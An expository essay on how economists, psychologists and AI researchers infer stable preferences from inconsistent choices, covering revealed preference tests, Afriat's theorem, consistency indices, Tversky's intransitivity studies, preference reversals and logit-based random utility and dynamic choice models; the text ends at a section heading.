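# Recovering stable human preferences from inconsistent or conflicting choices

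## What does it mean to recover a preference from conflicting choices?

Recovering a preference means inferring what a person wants from what they choose. Economists do it to estimate demand and judge policies, neuroscientists to learn what the brain computes when someone chooses, and AI researchers to give machines goals that match human ones. All three usually look for a single ranking of the options, or a set of numbers that represents one. But people often choose one thing in one setting and the opposite in another, and no single ranking fits both choices. Someone then has to decide which choice counts, and the choices alone may not provide enough information to do so.

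### From choices to a ranking

A preference relation is one person's ranking of options. It is complete if, for every two options, the person likes one at least as much as the other. It is transitive if a person who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z. A utility function assigns each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. This is impossible if a person prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, because the number for x would have to be larger than itself. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) notes in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that transitivity is necessary for such a scale and, when the options are finite or countable, also sufficient (assuming completeness). For larger sets, such as all possible quantities of bread and wine, the ranking must also meet a technical condition, usually continuity.

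Utility is ordinal when only the order of the numbers matters. If someone ranks tea over coffee over water, we can assign the drinks utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 2 and 1. Utility is cardinal when the relative sizes of the gaps matter too, so we can choose only the zero point and the size of the unit, as with a temperature scale. We can't infer the size of the gap from one choice of tea over coffee, but we can infer relative gaps from choices between gambles if we assume that the person maximises expected utility (the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). For example, if the person is indifferent between coffee for certain and a coin toss between tea and water, the utility of coffee must be exactly halfway between those of tea and water.

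Researchers infer preferences from choice data, which records the options a person had, what they chose and the conditions they chose under. Some datasets also include repeated trials or the prices people put on items.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring how a person ranks options from the choices they make, an approach economists call revealed preference. If a person takes x when y was available, we infer that they prefer x to y. This inference is safe only if the person does not take y on another occasion when x was available, a requirement called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Where the axiom holds, as Douglas Bernheim (2008) explains in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, "x is strictly revealed preferred to y" means that the person picks x, and not y, from the pair, which we can observe without a theory of the person's mind.

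When the axiom fails, Bernheim calls the result a choice reversal, and Samuelson's step implies both that x is preferred to y and that y is preferred to x. Detecting longer loops, through three or more options, requires a stronger test. For purchases within a budget, the usual one is GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. All these tests assume that the person's tastes don't change between observations, so someone who stopped liking coffee last spring can fail them without being irrational.

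### Five kinds of inconsistency

The simplest kind of conflict is random variation, where a person's choices differ even though nothing about the situation has changed. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who broadly prefers apples to bananas but still sometimes takes a banana.

A cycle is a loop of preferences through three or more options. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) describes a poll in which the options were three-way splits of a budget. One set of answers ranked 25/50/25 above 42/32/26, and 42/32/26 above 25/32/43, but 25/32/43 above 25/50/25.

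Choices can also depend on the frame, a feature of the situation that changes what a person chooses but, in analysts' judgment, not what is good for them. For example, an employee might stay in a pension plan when enrolment is automatic but not join if it required a signature.

A person's choices can reverse over time, as when someone sets an alarm for six and switches it off at six. Timing can be treated as another frame, but it deserves separate treatment because the person may foresee the reversal and try to prevent it, for instance by putting the clock across the room.

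Finally, several valuation systems (brain processes that each assign values differently) may compete within one person. A driver who knows that the office has moved may still turn towards the old one, because the old route has worked hundreds of times. This is a claim about causes, whereas the other kinds are patterns that an observer could find in a record of choices. Competing systems could in principle produce any of those patterns. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals* cites evidence that the brain combines inputs from different processes to form the values behind a decision.

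### Tversky's cycles

Psychologists had searched for reliable cycles for years with little success before Tversky worked out how to produce them. His method starts with a rule that seems sensible. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so he ignores any gap of 3 IQ points or less and goes by experience instead. Applicant A has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, B has 123 and four years, and C has 126 and two years. The employer picks A over B and B over C because of their experience. But A and C are 6 points apart, so he goes by intelligence and picks C over A.

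Tversky made five gambles, running from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. At each step, the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1/24, so the expected value (the prize times the chance of winning it) rose from $1.46 to $1.83 across the series. The students saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to overlook. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the 8 who showed signs of the pattern, and had them choose between the gambles in every pair 20 times over five weeks.

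Because people's choices vary from trial to trial, Tversky counted x as preferred to y only if the person chose it more than half the time. The corresponding version of transitivity, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if x is preferred to y and y to z, then x is preferred to z. Six of the eight students violated it, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. One student chose the gamble with the larger prize 75 to 85 percent of the time when the two gambles were neighbours in the series, but only 15 percent of the time when they were at opposite ends. Another explained in an interview that they went for the payoff when the difference was small and the probability when it was big. Yet the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

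Researchers still dispute how much this proves. Statisticians later found a flaw in Tversky's test, and reanalyses have left between one and three of the original 18 students with clear violations. A deeper objection is that transitive rankings can produce cyclic choices. Suppose that on each trial a person draws one of three rankings at random: x-y-z, y-z-x or z-x-y. Each ranking is transitive, but x beats y in two of the three, y beats z in two, and z beats x in two, so the person's majority choices form a cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argued, partly on such grounds, that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was lacking.

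The same arithmetic applies to three people with one ranking each, so pooled data can make a group of people with consistent preferences look like one inconsistent person. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example from an experiment in which 31 people chose between 17 snacks. When their choices are treated as one person's, 41.8 percent of the possible triples break a stricter rule, under which x must beat z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. By that rule, KitKat should have beaten fruit snacks more than 83.9 percent of the time, but it did so only 61.3 percent of the time.

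The evidence on individuals since 2011 has moved somewhat in Tversky's favour. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed his data and six replications and found the predicted cycles in about a third of participants. In about a third of those cases a transitive model fits as well, which leaves roughly one participant in five with clear cycles. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to exclude loops that noise could explain. Among the loops in which their method could establish every preference, an average of 19 percent in one dataset and 14 percent in another were still intransitive.

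Still, Tversky acknowledged that these gambles were designed to produce inconsistent choices. When he widened the steps in probability, the number of students in a new group of 36 who met his screening criterion fell from 13 to 6. In the budget study, which was not designed to produce inconsistency, 69 of 76 participants were transitive within every group of questions, but only 26 kept the same order when the same comparisons were repeated in transformed versions. A low count of cycles is also weak evidence of a settled ranking, because some random ways of choosing among three options rarely produce cycles (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012).

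### Preference reversals

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) obtained contradictory rankings of the same two options by changing the question. They paired a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest win, with a "$ bet", with a lower probability of a large win. In one pair, the P bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the $ bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The expected values are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

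In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If both answers reflected the same values, the chosen bet should have received the higher price. Instead, 127 students (73 percent) put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83 percent of students never made it.

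Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals. In their model, a proportion *p* of true preferences favours the P bet in both tasks, and people misreport at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Fitting the model to their three experiments required *p*(1 − *p*) to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but it cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of *p* fits. Even the closest possible value, *p* = 0.5, implies that the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but in the first experiment they made up 42.5 and 3.1 percent of responses.

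The reversals persisted when students played for real money. In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and repeated chances to reconsider. Six reversed in the predicted direction every time they could, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also transcribed an interview with one student who chose the P bet all three times but always priced it below the $ bet. He priced the P bet at 400 points each time, and the $ bet at 500, 650 and finally 550.

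A person who prefers the P bet but puts a higher price on the $ bet is open to a money pump. An experimenter could sell him the $ bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the P bet, and then buy the P bet back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and hold neither bet, and by his own answers he should be willing to start again. Of 11 students the experimenters interviewed, 6 changed some answers after a little persuasion, and 3 did so only after hearing about the money pump. The other 2 heard about it too, but refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

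Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount to win and adjust downwards, but not far enough. Choosing between bets has no such starting point, so people give the probabilities more weight. The way of asking therefore acts as a frame. Lichtenstein and Slovic found preference reversals again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, report that the effect persists even when people are helped to compare the bets while pricing them.

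However, the case against noise is less general than the 1971 test suggests. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) assembles 323 experiments that compare choices with valuations, and works out which results stable preferences plus noise could produce. If tastes and errors can vary freely between people, they could produce much of the range of possible results. So researchers often cannot refute stable preferences by comparing the share of a group that chooses the safe bet with the share that values it more highly. Lichtenstein and Slovic had better evidence because they had both answers from the same people, but their test relied on a simple model of error.

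### Predicting, describing and judging

"Recovering a preference" can mean forecasting what a person will choose, describing the process that produces the choice, or judging what would be good for the person. Succeeding at one of these does not mean succeeding at the others.

Bernheim points out that a shopper who uses a checklist to rule out products and buys whatever is left satisfies the weak axiom, so a utility function fits the purchases exactly. The function would be good for predicting purchases, but it would misdescribe how the shopper chooses, since the shopper never weighs up the options.

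It is harder to get from forecasting a person's choices to judging what is better for them. In another of Bernheim's examples, someone splits a sum of money fairly with a partner, purely to avoid guilt. This person might be happiest if somebody else imposed an unfair split in their favor, leaving them with the money and no guilt. Offering them a choice between deciding for themselves and having that split imposed may not reveal this, because they might turn down the imposed split to avoid the guilt of asking for it. Even if they choose the fair split every time, with perfect consistency, an observer still does not learn which outcome leaves them better off.

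Predicting what a person will choose and judging what is good for them differ more when the person's choices are inconsistent. A forecaster wants to include every habit, impulse and default that affects the choice. Someone judging the person's good may want to exclude some of these, and needs a reason beyond the fact that they affected the choice. The student in Tversky's study and the one in Lichtenstein and Slovic's were both predictable, and we have a fair idea of how they were deciding. Which gamble was better for them is a separate question. Some psychologists doubt that people have coherent preferences before they choose, and on their view the question may have no answer in terms of "true" preferences.

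### Ana's choices

To compare the methods, we will apply each one to the same invented case. Suppose all we know about Ana is how she chooses between fruit and cake. She picks fruit 9 times in 10 when she chooses a day ahead, but cake 7 times in 10 when she chooses on the spot.

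## How far are the choices from one utility function, and which one comes closest?

Economists usually first check whether any single utility function could have produced a person's choices. If none could, they measure how far the choices are from a set that a single utility function could have produced. Some then take the closest ranking or function as an estimate of what the person wants. Much of this work uses purchases at known prices, because the prices show what else the person could have afforded.

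### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose we see what a person buys on several occasions, at different prices. Each time they spend a budget on a bundle, such as two loaves of bread and four bottles of wine. Bundle x is directly revealed preferred to y if the person bought x when y cost no more. It is revealed preferred to y if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the person never buys y when x costs less.

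Here is a violation. Bread costs 1 and wine costs 2, and a person buys 2 loaves and 4 bottles for 10 when 4 loaves and 2 bottles would have cost 8. Later bread costs 2 and wine costs 1, and the same person buys 4 loaves and 2 bottles for 10 when 2 loaves and 4 bottles would have cost 8. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the other because the person bought it when the other was cheaper.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function fits all of them. A function fits if each bundle the person bought has at least as much utility as every other bundle they could have afforded.

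To build the function, we look for a utility number Uᵢ for each purchased bundle xᵢ, and a positive number λᵢ that acts as the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion. With pᵢ for the prices at purchase i, the numbers must satisfy the Afriat inequalities for every pair of purchases i and j:

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ)

The term pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) is the extra cost of bundle j over bundle i at the prices of purchase i. If j was cheaper, the term is negative and j must have lower utility than i. If j was more expensive, it may have higher utility, up to a limit. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016) note in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences* that the task for n purchases is to find 2n numbers that satisfy n² inequalities.

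Once we have the numbers, we can define the utility of any bundle x, including those the person never bought, as the smallest of the n values Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ). A purchased bundle xⱼ has utility Uⱼ, because one of its values is Uⱼ and the inequalities guarantee that none of the others is smaller. Any bundle the person could have afforded at purchase i costs no more than xᵢ at prices pᵢ, so its utility is at most Uᵢ. Each purchased bundle therefore has the highest utility of any bundle the person could afford at the time.

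GARP ensures that such numbers exist. Ignoring ties, we can list the bundles so that none is revealed preferred to one above it. We give the top bundle any U and any positive λ, then work down the list. Each new bundle gets a U low enough to satisfy the inequalities of the bundles above it, then a λ large enough to satisfy its own. Such a λ always exists because the person could not afford any of the higher bundles when they bought this one.

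For the bread and wine, the inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. No numbers satisfy both, because each bundle would have to be worse than the other.

### Measuring the size of a violation

A single mistake is enough to fail GARP, so economists also measure how serious the failure is. The most common measure is Afriat's efficiency index. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, x counts as directly revealed preferred to y only if y cost no more than *e* times what the person spent on x. The index is the largest *e* at which the choices satisfy GARP.

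In the example, 80 percent of each budget is 8, the price of the other bundle. At *e* = 0.8, neither bundle costs less than the reduced budget, so the two can be equally good and the contradiction disappears. At any higher *e* it remains, so the index is 0.8. One interpretation is that the person has a utility function but wastes up to 20 percent of their money pursuing it.

Other measures give different answers for the same two purchases.

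| Measure | Calculation | Bread and wine |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency index | Shrink all budgets by the same proportion | 0.8 |
| Varian's index | Shrink each budget separately, by as little as possible in total | 20 percent off one budget, nothing off the other |
| Houtman–Maks count | Drop as few choices as possible | 1 of 2 |
| Money pump index | Add up what a trader could extract, as a share of spending | 4 of 20, or 20 percent |
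| Minimum cost index | Delete the cheapest comparisons that break every loop | 2 of 20, or 10 percent |

Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced the money pump index in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. An imaginary trader buys each of the two bundles for 8 when the person does not want it and sells it to them for 10 when they do, making 4 on sales of 20. In *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) distinguish two versions of the pump and match each to a different notion of utility maximisation.

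The measures can disagree badly. Echenique and colleagues construct a loop of three purchases. For example, a person might spend 10 cents on each of the first two purchases, when the next bundle in the loop would also have cost 10 cents, and then spend $1 on the third, when the bundle that closes the loop would have cost 1 cent. Shrinking the budgets by any amount breaks the first two links, so the efficiency index is 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent person. But a trader who exploited the loop would make 99 cents on sales of $1.20, so the money pump index is 82.5 percent. The indices differ because the efficiency index depends on the weakest link in the loop, whereas the money pump index depends on the sum of the links. The Houtman–Maks count doesn't depend on the amounts of money, so it can discard a choice that a very small change in the budget would have reconciled with the rest.

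The measures also differ in how practical they are to compute. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, show that the mean and median money pump indices are computationally hard to find. With 26 purchases, there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible loops.

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 American households and found that 396 violated GARP at least once. The violations were typically worth about 6 percent of a household's food spending, or $12.80 in an average month. Errors in the recorded prices could account for violations of that size, although their statistical test rejects that explanation too rarely.

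### Could someone choosing at random pass?

A high score means little if almost any choices would produce it. If prices never change and only the budget grows, nobody who spends the whole budget can violate GARP, because they can't afford the bundles they buy when richer once they are poorer. A test has power only if the budgets cross often enough for it to detect a person who chooses without any preference. To check this, economists simulate people who choose at random from the same budgets or menus and compare their scores with those of the real people.

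*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) measures how far choices made without prices are from a single ranking. In its experiment, 138 people each chose from 50 menus of gift-card pairs. Gerasimou had to drop an average of 10.8 of each person's 50 choices to make the rest fit a ranking. No participant needed more than 28 dropped, while 97.5 percent of 10,000 simulated random choosers needed at least 30.

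Gerasimou also let people pick more than one option from a menu. Of the 100 participants whose choices came reasonably close to a ranking, 83 percent had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking. A person who likes two gift cards equally may take one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. A test that forces people to pick one option and rules out ties will wrongly count this as a contradiction.

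### Consistency and wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured the efficiency index in a sample of 1,182 adults from the Dutch public. Each person made 25 decisions online, dividing a budget between two accounts that they knew were equally likely to pay out. The computer varied the budget and the exchange rate between points in the two accounts. At the end, it picked one decision and paid 25 euro cents for each point in the winning account. GARP applies because points in the two accounts can be treated as two goods, like bread and wine.

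The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove the violations. About 23 percent of participants had no violations, and 45 percent scored above 0.95, a threshold suggested by the economist Hal Varian for treating someone as a utility maximiser. The test had plenty of power, since all 25,000 random choosers that Choi and colleagues simulated violated GARP, with an average index of 0.659. Among participants, scores were higher for men and for people who were younger, better paid or better educated. The widest gap, 5.1 percentage points, was between young and old.

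Choi and colleagues then compared scores with household wealth. After adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure, they found that households had 15 to 19 percent more wealth for each one-standard-deviation increase in the index of the person who managed their finances. Their main estimate used 517 households. Adding the household's income in earlier years hardly changed the result. They conclude that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that also matters outside it. A correlation can't establish this, since wealthier people may have had more practice at dividing money between accounts.

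A high score also doesn't guarantee good decisions. A person who puts everything in the blue account every time scores a perfect 1, because a utility function that counts only blue points fits all their choices. But when the red account offers more points, this person gets fewer than they could have had with the same chance of payment. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of every decision, with the two accounts swapped, to each person's record. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay, a sensible chooser should stay consistent in the combined record, but the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

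### Is consistency a trait of the person?

If the experiment measures a general ability, people who choose consistently in it should also choose consistently in a shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of each customer's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years, and gave the same people 22 decisions much like the Dutch ones.

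The average efficiency index was nearly identical in the experiment (0.941) and the supermarket (0.946). But the correlation between people's scores in the two settings was close to zero. It was just as low with the Houtman–Maks, money pump and minimum cost measures, so the choice of index does not explain the low correlation.

Part of the explanation may be that the supermarket scores carry little information about the shopper. For each person, Chen and colleagues shuffled the shares spent on each good among that person's budgets 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled record scored higher than the real one. With this test, they could distinguish 77 percent of people from random choosers in the experiment, but only 23 percent in the supermarket. Consistency in the supermarket also varied with the season, the time of day and discounts.

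In a second experiment, 302 other customers made decisions about risk, about sharing money with a stranger and about buying ham and tomatoes. This time people's scores were correlated across tasks, at 0.41 between risk and sharing, 0.31 between risk and food, and 0.25 between sharing and food. For supermarket purchases, correlations across types of food and across years were all below 0.2, though they rose when Chen and colleagues made stronger assumptions about the form of the preferences. These results make it harder to treat one experimental score as a measure of how well a person chooses in general, but they don't rule out the link with wealth, which could reflect a narrower skill.

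### From a score to a ranking

We cannot infer from an efficiency index of 0.8 which bundle the bread and wine buyer prefers. Dropping either purchase restores consistency, but the two options imply opposite preferences. To recover a preference, we need more choices and a rule for weighing them against each other.

More choices alone are not enough to recover a person's preference, even if the person never makes a mistake. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) gives the example of someone who always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. An experimenter asks about many pairs of fractions, but never about 0 or 1. However many pairs she tries, some continuous preference fits every answer and still ranks 0 above 1. She can avoid this problem by restricting the candidates in advance, for example to preferences in which more is always better. Under suitable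 conditions, any preference that fits the answers then gets closer to the true one as the number of pairs grows.

A later version of the work, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2020), extends the result to people who make mistakes. The estimate is the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. Under some technical conditions, it converges to the true preference if the person picks the better option from each pair more than half the time. The experimenter does not need to know how often the person makes mistakes.

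Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose a rule for menus of any size. To score a candidate ranking, take each choice and count the options on the menu that the ranking puts above the chosen one. The chosen option would have to change places with each of these for the choice to fit. The swaps preference is the ranking with the lowest total, and the swaps index is that total divided by the number of choices. In symbols, the index is the minimum, over all rankings *P*, of

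Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that *P* ranks above a)

where f(A, a) is the share of observations in which the person faced menu A and chose a.

To adapt one of their examples, suppose a person makes 100 choices. They take tea over coffee 40 times, coffee over water 40 times, water over tea 10 times, and coffee 10 times when all three are on offer. Ranking tea first, coffee second and water third requires 20 swaps. Every other ranking puts coffee above tea or water above coffee, so it requires at least 40. The swaps preference therefore puts tea above water, although the person never took tea when water was available. A rule that never overrules a choice would put water above tea.

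The number of swaps can differ from the Houtman–Maks count when menus are long. Taking the worst of ten options counts as nine swaps and taking the second best counts as one, but the Houtman–Maks count drops one choice in either case. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed an experiment in which 128 people aged 7, 11 or 21 chose from 11 menus. One participant needed two dropped choices or five swaps to become consistent. Another needed three of either, so the two measures rank these participants in opposite order. Such disagreements were rare. Among the 58 participants who were not fully consistent, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.97. The correlation between swaps and Afriat's measure was only 0.51.

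The main argument for swaps is a theorem that gives conditions under which they recover a person's true ranking. Suppose that for every pair of options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that contain both. If the data include every menu, the swaps preference is the true ranking. This is because any wrong ranking has two neighbours in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the total number of swaps only through choices of one or the other from menus that contain both. The person chose the better one more often from those menus, so the total falls. Repeating such exchanges keeps lowering the total until we reach the true ranking.

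The condition holds if mistakes come from random noise in how the person values the options (as in the logit model), from occasional slips, or from the effort of choosing carefully. The efficiency index has no such guarantee, because the cost of making an option unaffordable may be unrelated to how much the person likes it.

The condition can fail when people overlook options. A diner who would like the lentil curry best but rarely notices it at the bottom of the menu will rarely order it, and the swaps preference may rank it too low. We also can't check the condition from the choices alone, because it refers to the true ranking we are trying to find.

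### Fitting a simple formula

For purchases, Afriat's construction gives a utility function that fits consistent choices perfectly, but with 50 purchases it contains 100 numbers. Economists usually prefer a formula with one or two parameters, such as a degree of risk aversion. Such a formula may fit badly because the person is inconsistent or because it is the wrong formula for that person. Halevy and colleagues found a way to separate these two causes.

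For each purchase, they calculate the share of spending the person could have saved by buying the cheapest bundle that the formula rates at least as high as the chosen one. This share is the loss. If the formula multiplies loaves by bottles, both bundles in our example score 8. At the first prices, the cheapest way to score 8 is 4 loaves and 2 bottles, which cost 8. The person spent 10, so the loss is 20 percent, and it is the same for the second purchase. A formula that adds loaves and bottles does worse. Both bundles score 6, and six loaves would have cost 6 at the first prices, so the loss is 40 percent.

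Halevy and colleagues prove that the smallest possible loss, across all well-behaved utility functions, equals one of the consistency measures. If we judge a function by its largest loss, the minimum is 1 minus the efficiency index. If we combine the losses from all the purchases, it is Varian's index. Hence

total loss = inconsistency + misspecification

where misspecification is the extra loss from insisting on a particular formula or family of formulas. With the largest loss as the criterion, the bread and wine buyer has an inconsistency of 20 percent under every formula. Multiplying adds no misspecification, and adding the quantities brings a further 20 points.

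A utility model can fit a consistent person's choices worse than an inconsistent person's. Halevy and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model of choice under risk to data from an earlier experiment. One participant satisfied GARP perfectly, but the best-fitting version of the model had a loss of 13.2 percent, all from misspecification. Another violated GARP 114 times, yet the loss was 5.6 percent, about half from inconsistency and half from misspecification.

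They then tested whether their method predicts new choices better than least squares, which picks the parameters that bring the predicted purchases as close as possible to the actual quantities. First, 203 people made 22 budget choices each, and a computer fitted the model to each person's choices by both methods. It then generated nine pairs of options per person for which the two fits predicted different choices. The new method predicted 54 percent of the resulting 1,827 choices correctly, and least squares predicted the other 46 percent. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Among the 29 people whom both methods classed as seeking risk in small gambles, the new method did better, predicting 62.5 percent of choices correctly.

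Halevy and colleagues treat the fitted function as an approximation to the data and take no position on why people depart from it. They don't claim that the function is what the person wants, and predicting better does not show that it is. Apesteguia and Ballester go further and interpret the swaps as a loss of welfare. Under this interpretation, an overruled choice left the person worse off.

### What the closest ranking overrules

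Ana's choices between fruit and cake involve no prices, so we can't calculate an efficiency index for her, but we can count swaps. Suppose she made ten choices a day ahead and ten on the spot. She took fruit 9 times in the first group and 3 times in the second, for a total of 12 fruit and 8 cake. With only two options, each choice that contradicts a ranking counts as one swap, so the swaps index and the Houtman–Maks count lead to the same ranking. It puts fruit first and contradicts 8 of the 20 choices.

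The ranking closest to Ana's choices overrules 8 of them. If she had tossed a coin every time, the closest ranking would have overruled 8.2 on average. Her behaviour is still far from random, since she made 7 of the 8 overruled choices on the spot.

The answer also depends on when we observed Ana's choices. If her habits were the same but we had 10 choices made a day ahead and 30 made on the spot, we would expect 18 for fruit and 22 for cake, and the closest ranking would put cake first. The top option changes from fruit to cake once on-the-spot choices are more than twice as common in the data as advance ones. Since this change comes from the mix of occasions and not from Ana, we would need a reason to think that the mix in our data is the right one for judging what she wants.

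If we call "fruit first" her preference, we must also assume that the choices that contradict it were mistakes. On that assumption, she makes a mistake one time in ten when she plans ahead and seven times in ten when she chooses on the spot. The condition in Apesteguia and Ballester's theorem then holds for the 20 choices together but fails for the on-the-spot choices. If we had only those, their method would recover the wrong ranking.

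Perhaps she wasn't making mistakes. She may want fruit for tomorrow and cake for now, because she is hungrier when the food is in front of her. If we treat "cake now" and "cake tomorrow" as different options, we can rank fruit above cake for tomorrow and cake above fruit for now, and overrule only 4 of the 20 choices. The lower count doesn't prove this description is right, because splitting options more finely never increases the number of choices we have to overrule. If we split them until no two occasions are alike, any choices will fit.

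## What follows if inconsistency is treated as random error?

We can find the ranking closest to a person's choices without explaining why some choices contradict it, but a random utility model offers an explanation. It assumes that each option has a fixed utility for the person, that a positive or negative random shock is added to each utility every time they choose, and that they take the option with the highest total. Someone who prefers apples to bananas will therefore sometimes take a banana. If the model is right, the frequency of contradictory choices shows how far apart the utilities are.

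### The logit choice rule

Let u(a) be the utility of option a and ε(a) its shock, so that the person picks the option with the highest u(a) + ε(a). To get probabilities out of this, we have to assume how the shocks vary. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden built his models of choice on independent shocks from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, and this is still the usual assumption. The probability of choosing a is then

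P(a) = exp(u(a)/σ) / Σ exp(u(b)/σ)

where the sum runs over all the options b, including a, and σ measures the size of the shocks. Economists call this the logit rule, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax.

The formula can be derived by setting σ to 1 and comparing exp(−u(a) − ε(a)) across the options. This quantity is smallest for the option with the highest total. When ε(a) has a Gumbel distribution, the quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at random, at an average rate of exp(u(a)). The chosen option is therefore the one whose event happens first. The probability of that is the option's rate divided by the sum of all the rates, as in the formula.

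With two options, the rule reduces to

log [P(a) / P(b)] = (u(a) − u(b)) / σ

The Bradley–Terry model treats inconsistent choices as random error around stable utilities, and AI companies use it to train language models on ratings pooled from many people. If someone chooses tea over coffee three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the estimated utility gap is σ log 3, or about 1.1σ, where σ is the scale of the random error. If they choose tea every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so their choices can't be used to estimate its actual size.

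We can learn only how large the gap between utilities is relative to the noise. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choices do not separate the scale of the utilities from the scale of the shocks, σ, so researchers usually set σ to 1. If Ben takes tea nine times in ten and Carl six times in ten, Ben may like tea more than Carl does, or his choices may just be less noisy. We would need other evidence, such as response times, to tell which.

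The rule excludes cycles in majority choices, because it makes the odds multiply along a chain of options. When choosing between neighbouring gambles, one of Tversky's students picked the one with the larger prize at least 75 percent of the time. Those are odds of at least 3 to 1 at each of four steps, which multiply to at least 81 to 1 for the first gamble over the last. Under the rule, the student should therefore have chosen the first gamble over the last at least about 99 percent of the time, but did so 15 percent of the time.

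Assuming independent shocks also leads to implausible predictions when two options are alike. On the spot, Ana takes cake 7 times in 10 and fruit 3 times. Suppose we add a second, identical slice of cake. Under the rule, each slice should be as popular relative to fruit as the first one was, so the odds become 7 to 7 to 3 and fruit's share falls from 30 to 18 percent. But a second slice gives her no new reason to avoid fruit. Economists have models with correlated shocks that avoid this result, though these models are harder to compute.

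### Choices that lead to other choices

In 1987 the economist John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, and regularly decided which engines to replace. Keeping an old engine saves money now but risks a breakdown later, so the best choice today depends on future costs. Economists call models of such decisions dynamic discrete choice models.

The model describes a situation as a state *s*, such as an engine's mileage. Taking action *a* brings an immediate reward r(s, a) and leads to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The logit rule still gives the probability of each action, but with Q(s, a), the action's total long-run value, in place of u(a). Two equations define this value:

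Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

The first sum runs over the possible next states and the second over the available actions. The two equations together make up the soft Bellman equation. V(s) is the value the person can expect from state *s* before they know the shocks. In the ordinary Bellman equation, which has no shocks, V(s) is the highest Q. The soft value is higher because the person can take whichever action gets the better shock. For example, if two actions are each worth 0 and σ is 1, the ordinary value is 0 and the soft value is log 2, or 0.69. Researchers estimate the rewards by finding the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. In the basic method, they solve the equations again for every candidate function.

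Every extra action adds a positive term to the sum inside V(s), so extra options never make the person worse off. This is awkward for a theory of conflicted people, because in this model someone who puts the alarm clock across the room to stop themselves switching it off only makes themselves worse off.

Economists estimate reward functions so that they can predict choices under conditions nobody has yet observed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data are little help in predicting the effects of a lower tax. Rust and four colleagues estimated what Danish consumers want from cars and simulated the market under other taxes. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and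 cut carbon dioxide emissions. The claim that most citizens would be better off assumes that the estimated utilities represent what people want, in addition to being useful for forecasting sales.

### Why economists and AI researchers reached the same equations

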